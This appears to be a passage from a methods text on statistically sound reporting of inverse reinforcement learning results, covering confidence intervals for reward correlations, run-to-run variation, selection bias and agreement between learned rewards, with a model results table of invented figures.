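A random seed doesn't always control everything in a run. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) learned rewards from people playing two simulated road games, crossing a street on foot and overtaking on a highway. In the crossing game, the seed determined the initial weights and the randomness in training, but not the order of the game's episodes, so repeating a run with the same seed could give a slightly different result.

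### Many steps from one reward

Suppose an evaluator scores 10,000 steps, from 50 episodes of 200 steps each, and finds r = 0.95. The usual way to put an interval around a correlation is Fisher's transformation,

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

which stretches the scale near 1 and −1. On this scale, the difference between 0.90 and 0.95 is about as large as the difference between 0.40 and 0.65. For n independent pairs that follow a bell curve, z has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). With 10,000 pairs the standard error is 0.01, and converting back to r gives a 95% interval of 0.948 to 0.952.

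This interval is too narrow even for the reward that the evaluator tested, because steps in the same episode resemble each other. If they were so alike that each episode counted as a single observation, n would be 50 and the interval would be 0.91 to 0.97. The right answer usually lies somewhere between these extremes, and the evaluator can estimate it by resampling whole episodes:

1. Draw 50 episodes at random from the original 50, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
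2. Keep every step of each episode drawn, and compute r over all these steps together.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the values of r.

If the episodes come from several policies, the evaluator should resample within each policy, so that each policy's share of the episodes stays the same. It makes sense to compare rewards on the same resampled episodes. An unusually hard set of episodes then affects every reward, and the differences between rewards are less noisy.

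Collecting more episodes makes the estimate of a reward network's correlation more precise, but it gives no information about the network that another run would produce, because all the learned scores come from the same network. The intervals from 0.948 to 0.952 and from 0.91 to 0.97 were therefore not meant to predict the correlations from other runs. If four further runs gave correlations of 0.93, 0.94, 0.92 and 0.40, the first interval would contain none of them and the second would contain only the first three.

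### Five runs, one of them bad

An algorithm whose five runs gave correlations of 0.95, 0.93, 0.94, 0.92 and 0.40 did very well four times and failed once. The mean is 0.83 and the standard deviation is 0.24. If a paper printed only "0.83 ± 0.24", a reader might imagine a moderately good algorithm with a lot of noise, even though no run scored near 0.83.

The ordinary 95% interval for the mean is

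0.83 ± 2.78 × 0.24/√5

where 2.78 is the multiplier from the t distribution for five values. This gives 0.53 to 1.13, which is impossible at the upper end because a correlation can't exceed 1.

Fisher's transformation fixes this. The five values of z are 1.83, 1.66, 1.74, 1.59 and 0.42, with a mean of 1.45 and a standard deviation of 0.58. The interval for the mean of z is 0.73 to 2.17, which converts back to correlations of 0.62 and 0.97. The mean itself converts back to 0.90, higher than the plain average, because the transformation gives more weight to differences near 1. (It can't handle a correlation of exactly 1, for which z is infinite.)

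The interval from 0.62 to 0.97 estimates the algorithm's average performance over many runs. It isn't meant to contain every run, and it doesn't contain the failed one. An interval meant to contain the next run's correlation has to be wider, and the same calculation with an extra factor of √6 gives −0.31 to 0.997. Even that interval assumes the values of z follow a bell curve, which is doubtful when four of them are close together and the fifth is far away.

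A paper with five runs should therefore print all five correlations. If there isn't room, the median and minimum are more informative than the mean and standard deviation. Here they are 0.93 and 0.40, so most runs went well and at least one did not. LFIRL's average correlation of 0.67 in the kitchen task over five runs could come from five similar runs or from four at 0.82 and one at 0.07, and someone deciding whether to use the algorithm would want to know which.

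Failures like this do occur, and one may explain AIRL's poor average in the transfer test by Szot and colleagues.

Five runs are also too few to estimate how often an algorithm fails. If one of five runs fails, the exact 95% interval for the failure rate is 0.5% to 72%. If a fifth of all runs fail, five runs will include no failure about a third of the time. A researcher who stopped after the first four runs in the example would have reported a mean of 0.935 with an interval of 0.91 to 0.96. If a tenth of all runs fail, the researcher would need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

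With three runs, a common number, the multiplier from the t distribution is 4.30, compared with 2.78 for five runs. The 95% interval then extends about 2.5 standard deviations either side of the mean, compared with 1.2 for five runs. In their main results table, Kim and colleagues gave the mean, lowest and highest value of each measure over the training runs. With three runs, a reader can work out the remaining value from these.

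### Several policies on each reward

Testing a reward by training new policies on it, as in a transfer test, adds another level of variation. Suppose the true return of a new policy varies with a standard deviation of 20 between reward runs and 10 between policy seeds on the same reward. If the evaluator learns k rewards and trains m policies on each, the standard error of the average return is

√(20²/k + 10²/(k × m))

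The table shows three ways to use ten policies.

| Reward runs | Policies per reward | True standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 20.2 |
| 5 | 2 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 7.1 |

An evaluator who trains ten policies on one reward sees only the variation between policy seeds. The ten returns have a standard deviation of about 10, so the standard error appears to be 10/√10 = 3.2, less than a sixth of the true figure. Training a hundred policies would make the mismatch worse, because the apparent standard error would fall to 1 while the true one would still be 20. The PointMaze experiment described earlier used nine policies trained on each fixed reward, so the spread of those nine returns also reflects only the variation between policy seeds. It is still useful for showing that a bad return wasn't due to one unlucky policy.

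With two policies trained on each of five rewards, treating all ten returns as independent gives a standard error of about 6.7 instead of 9.5. The sample size should be the number of reward runs, so the evaluator can average the two returns for each reward and compute the standard error from the five averages.

Learning a reward usually takes longer than training a policy on it, so there may not be time for ten reward runs. With the figures in this example and a fixed total training time, training a second policy per reward is worthwhile only if a reward run takes more than eight times as long as training a policy. Otherwise, it is better to use the time for another reward run. This threshold depends on the two standard deviations, which the evaluator can estimate only by training at least two policies on some of the rewards. The second policy also helps to diagnose failures. Two bad policies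 trained on the same reward suggest a problem with the reward, while one good and one bad policy suggest a problem with policy training.

### Choosing among runs

*Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bellman Gradient Iteration* describes an algorithm that starts with 30 randomly initialised candidate rewards and updates them all after each observed move. The paper always reports the true reward's correlation with the candidate that has the highest likelihood, meaning the one that best predicts the agent's moves, and omits the other 29 correlations.

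This selection is legitimate because the likelihood depends on the agent's behaviour, so a researcher could make it without knowing the true reward. But it means the 30 initialisations together make up a single reward run. To measure how much the result varies, a researcher would have to repeat the whole procedure several times, with 30 new initialisations each time.

The experiment compared linear rewards with neural-network rewards in two small grid environments. The neural network improved faster in one environment and the linear reward in the other. The full procedure was run only once for each setting, so this reversal could be due to chance rather than to the environments. The most likely candidate can also change from one move to the next, so a steadily rising curve doesn't mean that any one reward improved steadily.

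Choosing by the true reward is quite different. Suppose the correlations of individual runs follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The table shows the average correlation of the run each method would select from 30.

| How the researcher selects one run out of 30 | Average correlation with the true reward |
| --- | --- |
| At random | 0.70 |
| By a likelihood that correlates at 0.5 with the quality of the run | 0.80 |
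| By the correlation with the true reward | 0.90 |

The 0.80 is a fair result for the whole procedure, provided the paper reports that it took 30 runs. A user could not reproduce the 0.90 without knowing the true reward. Even selecting the best of just five runs by the true reward would raise the average to 0.82. The AIRL rewards in the PointMaze experiment had this kind of advantage, since each was the best of five runs.

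Leaving out failed runs is also a form of selection. In the five-run example, dropping the last run raises the mean from 0.83 to 0.935. A researcher may have a good reason to drop it, for instance if the policy trained alongside the reward never learned to imitate the expert. Anyone could check that without the true reward. Researchers should set the rule for excluding runs before the runs start, and the paper should report how many were excluded, because a user will have to spend compute on failed runs too.

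### When separate runs agree

When the true reward is unknown, researchers can still measure how well separate runs agree with each other. Kim and colleagues did this for rewards learned from human players, comparing standard AIRL with their own method, SC-AIRL, which assumes that people look only a limited number of steps ahead and that this number depends on the situation. For each participant, they correlated the rewards from two runs over all available actions in the states the participant had visited, then averaged the correlations over participants.

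| Comparison | Crossing game (52 people) | Highway game (47 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two runs of SC-AIRL | 0.796 to 0.799 | 0.868 to 0.876 |
| Two runs of standard AIRL | 0.843 to 0.850 | 0.833 |
| SC-AIRL and standard AIRL | 0.748 to 0.754 | 0.857 |

The ranges come from different pairs of runs. Each method had three runs, except for standard AIRL in the highway game, which had two and therefore only one pair.

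Variation between rewards learned separately by the same method provides a useful baseline for judging differences between methods. In the highway game, rewards from the two methods were about as similar as two rewards from the same method, so a researcher couldn't attribute the difference between them to the choice of method. In the crossing game, rewards from different methods were slightly less similar than two rewards from either method alone.

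Agreement between runs is much weaker evidence that the rewards are right. Suppose two learned rewards each have a correlation of 0.8 with the true reward. After rescaling, each one is 0.8 times the true reward plus 0.6 times an error that is unrelated to the true reward. The correlation between the two learned rewards is then

0.8² + 0.6² × (correlation between their errors) = 0.64 + 0.36 × (correlation between their errors)

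Two equally accurate learned rewards can agree weakly or perfectly, depending on how their errors are related. The rewards correlate at 0.28 if their errors are exact opposites, 0.64 if the errors are unrelated, and 1 if they are identical.

The reverse inference is even less secure. Two runs that agree at 0.80 could both have a correlation of 0 with the true reward, or a negative one. Agreement does set an upper limit, though. If n runs have an average correlation of c with each other, their average correlation with any true reward, measured on the same samples, is at most

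√[(1 + (n − 1) × c)/n]

For the three SC-AIRL runs in the crossing game, c is about 0.80, so their average correlation with the participants' true reward can be at most 0.93. Low agreement between runs is therefore clear evidence of a problem, but runs can agree closely and still all be inaccurate. Kim and colleagues compared raw rewards, so some of the disagreement may be due to shaping, which is harmless. The evaluator should correct the rewards for shaping before applying the limit.

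Runs of the same algorithm are likely to share errors because they share its assumptions. With enough data, for example, every run of Tran and colleagues' method would make the same mistake in the hall with two doors, so the runs would agree almost perfectly even though they were all wrong.

Agreement between learned rewards can be hard to interpret without a true reward, as the crossing game shows. Kim and colleagues divided the game into ten situations, according to where the player was on the road and how close the cars were. In all ten situations and all three runs, both methods learned a higher reward for moving up than for doing nothing. Yet in six of the ten, the participants more often did nothing. The learned rewards may still be right, since a person might wait now to collect a reward later. But both methods rely on the same adversarial training, so they could also share a bias,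 and more runs would not show which explanation is correct.

Runs can also agree closely on one quantity and only weakly on another. In the highway game, the three SC-AIRL runs all predicted between 71.5% and 72.0% of the players' actions correctly. But they agreed only weakly, with values of 0.17 to 0.28, in their estimates of how much each player's planning depth changed near another car. A narrow spread in prediction accuracy is therefore not evidence that the learned rewards, or anything else researchers infer from the model, will be stable.

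When the true reward is known, comparing the runs with each other can help explain a bad result. In the five-run example, if the errors are unrelated, the four good runs will correlate with each other at about 0.87 and with the bad run at about 0.37. A user without the true reward could therefore identify the bad run. This wouldn't work if four runs had made the same mistake and only the fifth had avoided it, because the run that disagreed with the others would be the best one.

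### A model results table

The table below shows how a paper could report the five-run example, using invented figures. Returns are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the average policy trained on the true reward scores 100.

| Reward run | Pearson's r (95% interval from resampling episodes) | Spearman's ρ | Returns of two new policies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.95 (0.93 to 0.97) | 0.91 | 88, 93 |
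| 2 | 0.93 (0.90 to 0.95) | 0.90 | 84, 79 |
| 3 | 0.94 (0.91 to 0.96) | 0.92 | 91, 86 |
| 4 | 0.92 (0.89 to 0.94) | 0.88 | 80, 87 |
| 5 | 0.40 (0.22 to 0.55) | 0.35 | 31, 22 |
| Median run | 0.93 | 0.90 | 83.5 |
| Lowest run | 0.40 | 0.35 | 26.5 |
| Mean over runs (95% interval) | 0.90 (0.62 to 0.97) | 0.85 (0.56 to 0.96) | 74 (41 to 107) |

The caption could read:

"We ran the complete learning procedure five times, each with a new random seed and 200 new demonstrations from the same expert. We excluded no runs and used the reward from the last of 1 million training steps, a limit we set in advance. The correlations are for single steps after VAL correction, on the same 300 episodes for every run: 100 from a random policy, 100 from the expert and 100 from policies trained on the learned rewards. The intervals for individual runs reflect only the choice of evaluation episodes. The intervals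 in the last row reflect variation between runs, including the new demonstrations, and treat each run as one observation. For the correlations, we used Fisher's transformation to compute the means and the intervals in the last row. We trained two policies from scratch on each frozen reward and averaged their returns before computing the figures in the last three rows."

A paper that compares nine methods on six tasks can't print a table like this for every combination. It could give the median and lowest values in the main table and publish the value from each run in an appendix or data file. Readers could then compute any other summary, and anyone who repeats the experiment could add new runs to the old ones.
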